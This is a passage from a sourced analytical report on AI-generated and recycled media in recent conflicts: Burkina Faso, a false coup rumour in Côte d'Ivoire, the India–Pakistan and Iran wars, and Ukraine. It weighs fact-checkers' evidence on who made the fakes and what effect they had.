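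The earliest copy that Full Fact could find, posted on YouTube on 24 May 2025, was labelled as altered or synthetic. Its description advertised a speech that the mainstream media wanted to hide, then stated that the video was "entirely fictional content created for entertainment purposes only". Such notices are easily lost when people copy a video to another platform. ADF Magazine, a US military publication, cites a Euronews report on another fictional video, about a French aid worker arrested for spying in Burkina Faso. That video lost its disclaimer as it spread and gained millions of views, and the Russian state outlet Pravda then amplified it.

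Many viewers did not mind being told that the speeches were fake. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* reports that when the singer Patti Boulaye shared one on LinkedIn, many of the more than 300 commenters thought it was real, but a sizeable group recognised it as fake and embraced it anyway. A Kenyan law student told New Lines Magazine's *Africa’s AI Strongmen* that the clips "speak to a truth I feel inside". One viewer, commenting on a speech that the magazine says more than 26 million people watched and shared, wrote that if this was AI, AI should lead them.

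### Money, admiration and the state

There is fairly good evidence that people made these videos for money. HumAngle traced seven fake speeches, all released between 15 and 24 May 2025, to three YouTube channels called Pan-African Dreams, Black Rebellion and Univers Inspirant. The videos carried the kind of advertising whose revenue YouTube shares with creators. Univers Inspirant had more than six million views. Of its 112 videos, 106 featured Traoré and the other six praised past and present leaders of France, which suggests that whoever ran the channel was trying out topics rather than campaigning against colonialism. New Lines also found accounts that sold courses on how to profit from viral AI videos.

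HumAngle also concludes that one team in France ran all three channels, but the evidence for this is much weaker. HumAngle relied largely on AI language models, which compared the channels' descriptions and transcripts and found a common style, including the absence of filler words. Unrelated people would produce the same similarities if they had a chatbot write their scripts and copied each other's successful titles. Two of the channels gave France as their location, but HumAngle acknowledges that owners can disguise this.

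Admirers also took part, and some were paid too. France 24's *Hundreds of deepfake music videos are celebrating the president of Burkina Faso* (2025) counted 294 videos on 127 YouTube channels, with more than 8.6 million views, in which AI-generated versions of Beyoncé, Eminem and others sing Traoré's praises. A Nigerian who said he had made the most popular one told the journalists he started because he admired Traoré, and began charging about $1,000 per video when other people asked for similar ones. He would not name his customers, so it is unclear whether the government of Burkina Faso was among them.

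The evidence that the state directed the campaign is mostly circumstantial. On 27 April 2025 the government's news agency announced that Traoré was "worshipped around the world", citing a Ghanaian rapper who had posted "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré", also the title of many of the fake songs. Three days later the authorities held a global day of support for him. Most of the songs appeared in early May. Samba Dialimpa Badji, a disinformation researcher in Norway, told France 24 that the campaign was clearly coordinated but that there was no proof that the government was behind it.

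An anonymous Burkinabe communications specialist, quoted by The Standard in Kenya, made the more direct claim that some of the people spreading the videos work for the junta's online propaganda unit, the Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions. The source said the unit is led from the United States by Ibrahima Maiga, the commentator who posted the avatar clip in 2023, though his post doesn't corroborate the claim. The source ruled out direct links to Russia, while an American researcher in the same article, also anonymous, said some reports had found Russian connections. *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré* (Olaigbe, 2026) says that Traoré himself has used deepfakes to bury his record. On the public evidence, his government promoted the same slogans and benefited from the videos, but it is not known to have ordered them.

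Another, simpler explanation for the timing is that events in April gave people who made videos for views a reason to choose Traoré. His government said it had foiled a coup plot, and remarks by the American general Michael Langley about Traoré's use of the country's gold caused outrage and protests.

Official use of AI is better documented in neighbouring Mali. On 25 April 2026 jihadists and their separatist allies killed the defence minister and drove Malian troops and the Africa Corps, the Russian force that replaced Wagner, out of the northern town of Kidal. Bakary Sambe of the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, said that deepfakes and coordinated campaigns then presented the Russians favourably and disguised the defeat. His institute's study, summarised in allAfrica's *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information War* (2026), describes "systematic adoption"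 of generative AI by both the Africa Corps and the Malian authorities. Some of this content showed Malian victories and had nearly five million views. The separatists' supporters also had an AI-generated character, a fictional Tuareg fighter called Azzghim who denounced the Russians.

### The officer and the bribe

In June 2025 a video showed a woman in uniform, supposedly a military aide to Traoré, who said conspirators had offered her €500,000 to assassinate him. It drew thousands of reactions. The fact-checking organisation DUBAWA ran the video through Deepware and another detection tool, and one model gave a 98% probability that it was a deepfake. Such a score proves little by itself, as the Myanmar confession shows, but the picture of the officer also had visible signs of AI generation, and no credible news organisation had reported the bribe. The video should count as generated, though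 it is not a deepfake in the strict sense if the woman does not exist.

It is hard to say whom such a video helps. The story of a loyal officer refusing a fortune makes the ruler look beloved and his enemies look foreign and rich, which was also the theme of the music videos. But other officers who watch it also hear that somebody is plotting, and a soldier considering a coup may be encouraged to think he isn't alone.

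### The coup in Abidjan

Propaganda that supports a ruler can work slowly, and people do not have to take it literally. Someone who knows that Traoré never gave the speech may still admire him more for it. Propaganda meant to unseat a government usually has to convince particular people of a fact, such as that the president has fled, before they can check it. The Côte d'Ivoire rumour reached an enormous audience but failed to do this.

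Côte d'Ivoire remained close to France, and its president, Alassane Ouattara, was expected to seek a fourth term in October 2025. On 19 May, gunfire broke out in Abidjan, the largest city, during a fight over the leadership of a taxi insurance company. The same day Harouna Sawadogo, an activist in Burkina Faso with 200,000 TikTok followers, called on Ivorian soldiers to rise up. An hour later he announced in a video showing rapid gunfire that a coup was under way. The BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* identified the footage as coming from the fighting between India and Pakistan that month. The video had more than 800,000 views.

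The next day Mehmet Vefa Dağ, a Turkish-born politician in South Africa who had been calling for a coup in Côte d'Ivoire since at least 11 May, took up the story in English. He posted a video of the taxi dispute as evidence. It had 445 views on TikTok at first but reached 312,600 on X. Over three days he published more than 110 posts on X and 39 on TikTok, which DAIDAC says had over six million views. Other accounts, mainly from Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, joined in. DAIDAC and DUBAWA's *Ivory Coast on fire* traced the footage to its origins.

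| Presented as | What it showed | Views of a leading copy |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters in Côte d'Ivoire | A protest against new taxes in Nairobi, 2024 | Over 1 million |
| Soldiers arresting Ouattara | The arrest of his predecessor, Laurent Gbagbo, in 2011 | 889,800 |
| Soldiers after the coup | Soldiers from Guinea | 543,000 |
| Abidjan on fire | A fire at a shopping centre in February 2025 | Over 200,000 |
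| Crowds celebrating the coup | Football fans after a win over Senegal in January 2024 | Over 112,000 |

All of this was recycled footage. AI-generated material played a smaller part. The BBC reports that the YouTube videos about the coup, which together had millions of views, included AI-generated news reports, and DUBAWA found some AI-generated images among Dağ's posts. Neither organisation gives separate figures for the AI material.

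Two Nigerian publications, Tell and Leadership, then reported that at least 33 people had died. Tell cited Dağ's posts and attributed the lack of confirmation to an internet blackout. NetBlocks data, which tracks internet access, showed no blackout. The army chief, who had supposedly been assassinated, appeared at a public event within hours. On 22 May the defence minister, who was also supposedly dead, attended a ceremony in Bouaké, and Ouattara appeared at a prize-giving in Abidjan. In June, Dağ still insisted that the coup had taken place.

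There was no coup, and no soldiers or crowds are known to have acted on the rumour. A consultant in Abidjan told the BBC that she heard the rumour from friends abroad and was frightened when they wrote to ask whether she was safe. Most of the posts were in English, although the country's official language is French. The commenters who cheered for the soldiers were largely in other countries, while people in Abidjan could see for themselves that there was no coup.

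As with the Traoré videos, the motives were mixed. Sawadogo told the BBC that he prayed for a coup against Ouattara. A Kenyan YouTuber repeated the story to more than 200,000 viewers and later apologised. He said he earned money from some of his videos and that anything about Traoré did well. Côte d'Ivoire's communications minister traced the rumour to "neighbouring countries". The BBC found no evidence that the government of Burkina Faso or Russia was involved. DUBAWA calls the rumour an organised attempt to trigger real demonstrations, but prolific posting by the same accounts does not establish that.

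More rumours spread before the October election. Modern Ghana reported that Côte d'Ivoire's information security agency had linked a campaign about Ouattara to accounts with ties to Burkina Faso. This campaign also used simple forgeries, in this case fake screenshots of France 24.

### What generated video would have added

The fact-checkers exposed the Abidjan footage mostly by finding older copies, which a newly generated video would not have had. Such a video could also have shown the army chief reading a statement or Ouattara resigning, which the recycled clips did not. Pictures of anonymous soldiers are poor evidence that a particular president has fallen, though they can illustrate a coup that people already believe in.

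In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used AI to generate a fake news report in which a journalist in Paris announces that a colonel has taken power in France. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) reports that the video drew more than 12 million views, about twice what Dağ got from some 150 posts. According to Seneweb, the teenager had learned to make AI videos from YouTube tutorials and had started his business only that October. An African head of state who saw the report wrote to President Emmanuel Macron that he was "very worried", according to Macron's remarks quoted in heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Facebook refused to take the video down, and the teenager eventually deleted it himself.

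One generated clip can reach as many people as a whole campaign of recycled ones, and it can worry even someone with excellent sources. But the head of state asked about it, as a worried person usually can. In Abidjan, generated video would probably have made the first day more confusing and the fact-checkers' work slower. It would not have changed what residents saw in the street or stopped Ouattara from appearing in public.

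### Forgeries against the juntas

The military governments have also become targets. On 1 March 2026, as the United States and Israel were starting a war with Iran, a clip appeared to show a newsreader on Burkina Faso's state television announcing that Traoré was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. Several detection tools classed the clip as AI-generated, and the station disowned it. One post still passed 500,000 views, according to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*, which carries an investigation by Radio France Internationale and France 24. The same network of fake news outlets had altered a newsreader's voice in a genuine report to announce the sale of a power plant to Russia, and it spread a deepfake of the armed forces' chief of staff.

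Most of the network's Facebook pages were located in Côte d'Ivoire, but the journalists could not establish who ran them. None of the forgeries is known to have turned anyone against the juntas, and they may even help the juntas. Philip Brant, a researcher on jihadism in the region, pointed out that if such accounts keep inventing massacres, people will also disbelieve reports of real ones, which would help armies accused of killing civilians.

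### Coup attempts since late 2025

Soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, tried to take power in Benin on 7 December, and attacked the presidential palace in Niger on 28–29 August 2026. No synthetic media is known to have played a part in any of these events. This finding is fairly weak, because a cloned voice shared on WhatsApp or played to a few officers could easily have escaped notice.

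The falsehoods that fact-checkers recorded were simpler and came after the soldiers had acted. In Guinea-Bissau, a TikTok account claimed that the new ruler would hold office for three years instead of one. After the coup attempt in Benin, a written post claimed that all the soldiers involved had been killed. It had about 123,000 views when News Verifier Africa's *All The Soldiers In The Failed Benin Republic Coup Have Been Killed* checked it. Similarly, after the July 2023 coup in Niger, a post with a mislabelled video of a weeping "minister" passed ten million views. But Inkstick's *Disinformation Around Niger’s Coup Falls in the Crosswinds of Geopolitics* found that only a few of the accounts behind the disinformation campaigns were run from Niger, where 22% of people used the internet.

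In Benin, the mutineers appeared in person on state television to announce that they had removed the president, but loyal troops defeated them the same day. Ehigiator (2026) reported in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* that Niger's national channel, Télé Sahel, went off the air for just over an hour during the fighting there. A forged announcement would have been hard to refute in that hour, but none is known. On 1 September the channel broadcast a man who introduced himself as Captain Roger Gabriel and accused Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, France and Chad of backing the mutiny. Benin and Chad denied the accusation, but neither is reported to have called the recording a fake.

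## India and Pakistan in 2025, Iran in 2026: fakes and denials in fast-moving wars

During the false coup in Abidjan, residents could see from the street that nothing had happened, but claims about an air war are much harder to check. Hardly anyone can confirm whether a jet came down at night across a border, and the governments that know may keep it secret. India and Pakistan fought such a war in May 2025, and the United States and Israel began another against Iran on 28 February 2026.

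### A forged admission

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan in retaliation for an April attack that had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed states exchanged missiles, drones and shellfire until a ceasefire on 10 May. A video that appeared on 8 May seemed to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani armed forces' chief spokesman, telling a press conference that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. At his real briefing that day, he admitted no such loss and said that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025).

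A video in which Pakistan appears to admit losing two fighter jets is a deepfake. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News, in *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*, traced the footage to a press conference of 27 December 2024, where the same journalists sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. Chatterjee reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that Hany Farid found it was probably a lip-sync, with an AI-generated voice that did not quite match the mouth. Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights organisation in Pakistan, told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in an article republished by RNZ (2025), that the lip-sync was "nearly perfect". She recognised the fake by its Urdu, which included words that Indians typically mispronounce. Many Indian viewers would probably have missed that clue.

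Several Indian news outlets repeated the admission on 8 May. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal ran articles about it. Alt News found that the Times of India later rewrote its headline and text and that the other three removed their reports. The story was plausible because neither government was open about its losses. Pakistan denied losing any aircraft, and India did not confirm until June that it had lost some.

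The correction took roughly a day. An account on X that follows open-source evidence warned on 8 May that the video seemed altered, and Chatterjee's article with Farid's analysis appeared at 1:15 p.m. the next day. But many people who saw the video on X saw no correction there. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found that neither of the two most popular posts had received a Community Note, a correction that X users write and the platform displays under a post. By 14 May those posts had 824,800 and 365,000 views. Sagar and Mahajan (2025) write in *The Digital Frontier* that people shared the clip nearly 700,000 times, but that is probably the number of views, since the most-viewed post had only 1,300 likes.

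ISD's figures also allow a comparison with other falsehoods about the conflict.

| Item | What it was | Views of a leading post | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry admits losing two jets | Deepfake | 824,800 | None |
| Donald Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | Deepfake | 793,300 | Within a day |
| Karachi's port is in ashes | Written claim | 2 million | None |
| Footage of the burning port | Recycled footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
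| Montage from a Pakistani government account | Included a clip from a video game | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |

The Karachi claim reached more people and spread further in the news than the deepfake, although it began as a sentence on X. At least ten Indian channels reported an attack on the port. Major channels also announced that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested and that its prime minister had surrendered, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026). Some people who spread falsehoods saw this as contributing to the war. According to CSOH's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), both sides ran coordinated campaigns, and Indian pro-government influencers openly called theirs "electronic warfare". Fact-checkers could not keep up. One of them, Uzair Rizvi, said in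 Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that a month's worth of misinformation had arrived within a few hours.

### What the forgery could have set off

No official in either country is known to have acted on the forged admission. Dad believed it had undermined Pakistani morale and inflated India's victory. The newspaper reports support the second claim, but nobody has measured Pakistani morale.

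The video was also unlikely to provoke an escalation. Pakistan's commanders knew how many jets they had lost, and India's commanders had their own radar and their pilots' reports. In the forged speech, Chaudhry calls the losses an emotional blow, says Pakistan does not believe in war, and urges the other side to choose dialogue. An Indian official who believed him might have wanted to press the advantage, but would have had no reason to fear an imminent attack.

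A false report of an attack would be more dangerous, because a government may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The Karachi rumour came closer to this, especially on 9 May, when the port's own X account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port blamed hackers. Pakistani officials could check the port for themselves, so even a post from its official account was unlikely to mislead them. ISD warns that falsehoods in the news can undermine de-escalation efforts, but it does not identify any decision that these falsehoods changed.

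The case shows that a deepfake can get past the editorial checks of large newspapers during a war between nuclear powers. It offers little evidence about what would happen if a forgery concerned something commanders could not check quickly, and one four-day conflict is too small a sample to be reassuring.

Forgers kept using the same format after the ceasefire. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, exposed a deepfake in which India's army chief admitted to losing six jets and 250 soldiers. In November 2025 an Indian pilot died when his jet crashed at the Dubai Air Show. Within hours, a deepfake showed the head of India's air force criticising the government for buying Indian-made aircraft. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes this second video as part of a coordinated campaign against India.

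### Iran: invented strikes and real damage

The opening strikes of the 2026 war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against Israel and several Gulf states. By 4 March the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh thought the war might already have set a record for the number of viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, a survey of fact-checks by European public broadcasters. Nobody has a full count, but the British charity Full Fact identified at least 20 widely shared items, including recycled footage, and called them a fraction of the total. A separate BBC analysis found that AI-generated footage and satellite images had attracted hundreds of millions of views. Both figures appear in Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*.

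Many of the fakes showed strikes. Telegram channels linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard circulated "apocalyptic footage" of missiles landing on an Israeli city. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) judged the video AI-generated because the same rooftop pattern repeated across the whole neighbourhood. In a generated video of Tehran under bombardment, some missiles travelled upwards after impact. Other fakes showed the Burj Khalifa in Dubai exploding and Jerusalem in ruins.

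Fakes of destroyed targets were harder to discuss because some of the targets really had been hit. Accounts that supported Iran's government posted a picture of a wrecked American early-warning radar in Qatar. The picture was evidently generated, because it shows a solid octagonal antenna standing on the ground, while the real radar has circular panels and sits on a large building. But satellite images confirmed that an Iranian projectile had damaged the real radar. Someone who read only that the picture was fake could easily have concluded that the attack was fake too. According to Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, an Iranian news outlet also published a generated satellite image of a devastated US base in Qatar, and investigators recognised the image as fake by its nonsensical coordinates and an invisible Google watermark.

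*AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* describes other generated videos that showed captured American soldiers and burning US embassies. Opponents of Iran's government had generated videos of its forces fleeing. One showed a member of the Revolutionary Guard hurrying his family into a car, and another showed masked men with illegible passports, supposedly Guards escaping to Afghanistan. Officials also made claims about enemy losses without pictures. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that more than 500 American troops had died, at a time when the US military had confirmed six deaths.

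At least one government openly used synthetic speech in its leader's name. The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a 72-second video in which Benjamin Netanyahu, who does not speak Persian, urges Iranians in Persian to take to the streets and finish off the regime. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real and the audio AI-generated. The message was presumably his own, but he had never spoken the words, and listeners also had to watch for hostile forgeries during the war.

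President Trump is the most senior person reported to have believed a fake. He reportedly thought an AI-generated video of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire was real until a general told him the ship was undamaged. Both he and the African head of state who worried about a coup in Paris could ask someone whether the events were real.

### Payment for views

Some of the people who posted fakes wanted money. X shares revenue with creators whose posts attract enough attention, so a fake video of an explosion can earn money whichever side it appears to hit. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, said a man in Pakistan had posted AI-generated war videos from 31 hacked accounts, which he had renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the war began.

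On 3 March X announced that it would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing it, and permanently if they did it again. This gives people who post for a government or out of conviction no reason to stop. Creators can also still earn money from labelled fakes, which other users can then copy without the label, as happened with the invented speeches attributed to Burkina Faso's ruler. There are no published figures on how much creators earned from the war or what share of the fakes came from people seeking payment.

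### Real photographs that AI had retouched

A widely shared photograph from early March shows a real encounter, in which a Kuwaiti man confronts a kneeling American pilot who has just parachuted from his jet. The pilot has four fingers on each hand, and the file contains Google's AI watermark. However, a video showed the same scene, satellite images confirmed the place, and Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three American warplanes that day. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes how journalists at the news agency AFP found an earlier, blurry copy that detection tools classed as authentic. Somebody had probably used AI to sharpen that copy, and the software had generated the missing detail.

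Another AI-altered picture, of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq, showed a much larger blaze and smoke column than the original photograph. Unlike the previous picture, it gave a false impression of how serious the event was.

Altered images also got through professional photo agencies, which news organisations usually rely on to check images. According to DW, agencies blocked a supplier called SalamPix, or told their clients to remove its pictures, after AI-manipulated images were discovered.

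### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall had separated the two since at least 2016. At about 11:20 a.m. on 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the compound and the school. Iranian authorities initially reported about 170 deaths. A later count was 156, including 120 pupils.

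Authentic evidence was available the same day. Residents and aid workers filmed people digging through the rubble, and journalists compared these videos with older pictures of the school. European broadcasters confirmed its location with satellite images, eyewitness videos and the Persian signs on two Revolutionary Guard buildings nearby.

On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of excavators digging rows of small graves. The photograph was authentic. He wrote in the caption that the graves were for more than 160 "innocent young girls", but the later count of dead pupils lists 47 girls and 73 boys.

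AI-generated images began circulating within days. One showed parents leaning over long rows of shrouded bodies with portraits on them. Full Fact found that a British member of parliament, Zarah Sultana, was among those who shared it as real. The forensics specialist Siwei Lyu noted that several shrouds carried the same portrait and others had only featureless smears for faces. Lead Stories' *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* (2026) reports that the X account that seems to have posted the image first, on 3 March, later said it had shared the AI-generated picture "symbolically". Iran's embassy in Austria published another generated image, of a blood-spattered schoolbag. The embassy could have used real photographs of the atrocity, and its fake gave sceptics a reason to doubt them.

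The best-documented dismissals, however, targeted authentic pictures. According to Alimardani and Rigot, accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad called the photograph of the graves AI-generated. In India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports the governing party, told an opposition politician who had shared the photograph that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) found that his post had more than 600,000 views. He did not mention AI and was apparently trying to embarrass a domestic opponent.

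Chatbots added to the confusion. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also placed the graves in Indonesia, and Google's Gemini attributed them to the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. When users asked Grok about an authentic photograph of the destroyed school, it wrongly linked the picture to a 2021 attack in Kabul and repeated the mistake for hours. None of the fact-checkers reported anyone citing the fake funeral or the schoolbag to argue that the children had not died. The fakes could plausibly have made such doubts easier, but the evidence for Minab does not show that they did.

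Alt News settled the question of the graves with ordinary methods. A reverse image search led to Araghchi's post and to a copy that Reuters had distributed on 2 March. Iran's embassy in India had published four more photographs of the burial site, whose layout matched that of Minab's cemetery on Google Maps.

Investigators had to do more to establish who was responsible. Some social media users falsely claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had admitted hitting the school by mistake, and shared a photograph of a supposed misfire that came from Zanjan, a city far to the north. On 7 March Trump also blamed Iran. But satellite images showed small, round entry holes in several roofs of the compound, a sign of precision weapons. The US military's own inquiry attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk missile in preliminary findings that became public on 11 March. In September a UN fact-finding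 mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime.

### False forensics

In other disputes, people tried to prove that authentic photographs were fake by imitating forensic work. On 1 March the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-affiliated news outlet. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures and concluded that they were very likely all AI-generated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed the heatmaps to two specialists. One said the heatmaps did not mark the kind of flaw such a map should locate, and the other believed AI had generated the heatmaps themselves.

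A second photographer recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position, which is strong evidence that Kouchari's pictures were authentic. Kouchari published the unedited versions, but wrote that no proof would satisfy his accusers. His post received 615 likes before he deleted it.

On 9 March an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute applied error level analysis, a real forensic technique, to a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. The analysis saves an image again and displays how much each area changes, because a pasted section may have a different compression history from the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, and taking a screenshot creates compression traces of its own, so the result could not show whether anyone had altered the original. The thread still received more than 600,000 views. According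 to anlen and Alimardani, the belief in a forgery "had already taken hold" among Iranians abroad, but their evidence is how widely the screenshots spread, which does not show what people believed.

### Who gains from doubt

The same difficulty affects Alimardani and Rigot's broader argument. They point out that governments used to hide atrocities by controlling the evidence, as Ethiopia did when it cut communications during the war in Tigray. Now anyone can obscure an atrocity by circulating synthetic media or calling real evidence fake. The lie can work even if it is later disproved, because it only has to create an "interval of doubt" in which disbelief first spreads. Victims are then left to prove what happened to them.

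Their examples show that people attempt such denials in many wars. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital, and others circulated the result as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. In May 2025 viewers dismissed authentic footage of Palestinians cheering at an aid site as AI-generated because they distrusted the organisation that ran the site. Farid found no signs of AI in the footage. It is a perceived deepfake, and this time the accusers thought they were defending Palestinians.

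The argument about Iran's own crackdown is weaker. After security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted a generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the massacres. Alimardani and Rigot write that the exposed fake gave the regime a means to cast suspicion on all documentation of the killings. They do not cite any official who used it this way or anyone who was persuaded by it.

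Alimardani and Rigot come closest to evidence of changed beliefs when they describe the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. They write that some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences themselves. They cite *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) and give no survey figures. The Iranian fact-checkers of Factnameh did record such accusations during that war. In EDMO's *The first AI war*, they describe how people wrongly claimed that a photograph of a corpse in Tehran came from Syria. But Alimardani and Rigot attribute the disbelief to decades of official lies, and people who had learned to distrust the government could have doubted its casualty figures without knowing about AI.

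Experiments can test whether a false denial changes minds, but no known experiment has used the photographs from Minab. Studying Iranians inside the country would also have been difficult in 2026, when internet connectivity there had fallen to about 1% of its normal level. Most people in Iran could hardly have seen the fakes or the denials online, so any effect was probably larger among Iranians abroad and people in other countries.

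Doubt about evidence also probably doesn't benefit every side overall. Doubt that helps a government deny its own crimes also weakens evidence of its enemy's. Iran's officials had long dismissed records of their violence as foreign fabrications, and at Minab they saw others dismiss an authentic photograph in the same way. That doubt did not prevent the American inquiry from identifying the missile within two weeks, or 46 US senators from demanding an explanation. In November the Pentagon had still not formally accepted responsibility. It said its investigation was continuing, an answer that did not require it to dispute any photographs.

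## Ukraine 2025–2026: invented surrenders and invented captures

The synthetic media that spread from Ukraine in late 2025 and 2026 mostly showed unknown soldiers, whereas many of the fakes from the war with Iran showed burning targets that the public could name. Some of the soldiers wept or laid down their weapons, and others held Russian flags in villages that Russia had not captured. President Zelensky could personally rebut a forged surrender in March 2022, but when the soldier is invented, there is no real person to deny that he surrendered.

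### Weeping conscripts and two members of parliament

In November 2025 Russian troops were closing in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine that they had been trying to take for more than a year. During the battle, dozens of AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering, or crying on their way to the front, drew millions of views, according to AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. In one, a soldier who says he is leaving Pokrovsk walks easily with a cast on his leg. A stretcher floats, and legs without bodies fade in and out of the background.

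The clip that fact-checkers traced most fully shows a young man sobbing in the back of a military vehicle. He says that the army has drafted him, that he is heading to the town of Chasiv Yar and that he is only 23. DW found the clip in a dozen languages, with at least 1.8 million views on one Hungarian X account. Ukraine had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024, but never to 23. The man's helmet fitted badly and did not match standard Ukrainian equipment. A facial recognition search led to Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian video streamer from St Petersburg.

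The clip seems to have first appeared on an anonymous TikTok account, since deleted, that had posted dozens of similar scenes. Most had a few thousand views, but two had more than 800,000, one had over 1.5 million and the most popular had over 2.1 million. Some carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A reporter for the Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* (2025) ran the Chasiv Yar clip through a detection tool, which attributed the picture and sound to Sora. The borrowed face and the wrong age are better evidence than the tool's result, and together they leave little doubt that AI generated the clip.

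The face of Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York, also appeared regularly. He told DW that he had no connection to the videos and had not consented to them. The clips with Gubanov's or Ivanov's face are technically deepfakes, but whoever made them presumably wanted viewers to see an ordinary conscript, not a streamer. Using real faces was a mistake for the forger, because fact-checkers could search for them and, unlike invented faces, they belonged to people who could come forward.

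It is unclear who was behind the videos. According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state agency, said the accounts spreading the Pokrovsk clips showed signs of a coordinated network created to promote Kremlin narratives abroad. The agency represents one side in the war, but the foreign-language captions are consistent with its claim, and AFP found the videos in Greek, Romanian, Bulgarian, Czech, Polish and French posts, on the website of a Russian weekly and in a Serbian tabloid. However, people who only want views also post dozens of nearly identical clips, as the TikTok account that switched from cats to Sudan had done a few weeks earlier. TikTok told AFP it had deleted the accounts that appeared to be behind the videos. OpenAI said it had investigated but gave no details.

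After Putin's press conference of 27 November, a blogger with ties to the Kremlin accused Russian state media of using AI to generate videos of Ukrainians surrendering. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front daily, reported the accusation, and Ukrinform summarised it in *ISW rejects Russian claims that 'frontline in Ukraine will imminently collapse'*. The blogger had no obvious reason to help Ukraine, so his accusation deserves some weight, but it doesn't show who made the clips on TikTok.

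Analysts quoted by AFP and the Kyiv Independent thought the videos were meant to wear down Ukrainian morale and persuade foreigners that aid was pointless. Neither article cites a case of a soldier surrendering or a government changing its policy because of them. Carole Grimaud, a researcher at Aix-Marseille University, told AFP that the effect of a single fake is hard to measure but that repetition might change people's perceptions. Forgers can produce a new video of a crying conscript every day, which they could not plausibly do with a president's surrender, and a viewer who sees 20 of these videos may remember the impression after forgetting each one.

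Forgers also continued to impersonate politicians, an older method. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard found that the clips had about 130,000 views within two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That is about a sixteenth of the views of the most popular weeping soldier, though the figures come from different platforms and neither shows how many viewers believed what they saw. The article argues that such a clip can weaken trust in the politicians' later, genuine statements even if it fools few people. This is possible, but the article doesn't measure the effect.

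### How a false event gets a correct location

Outsiders can't visit most of the front line, so they map it largely from footage. When a video shows Russian soldiers in a village, analysts geolocate the video and may move the line on their maps.

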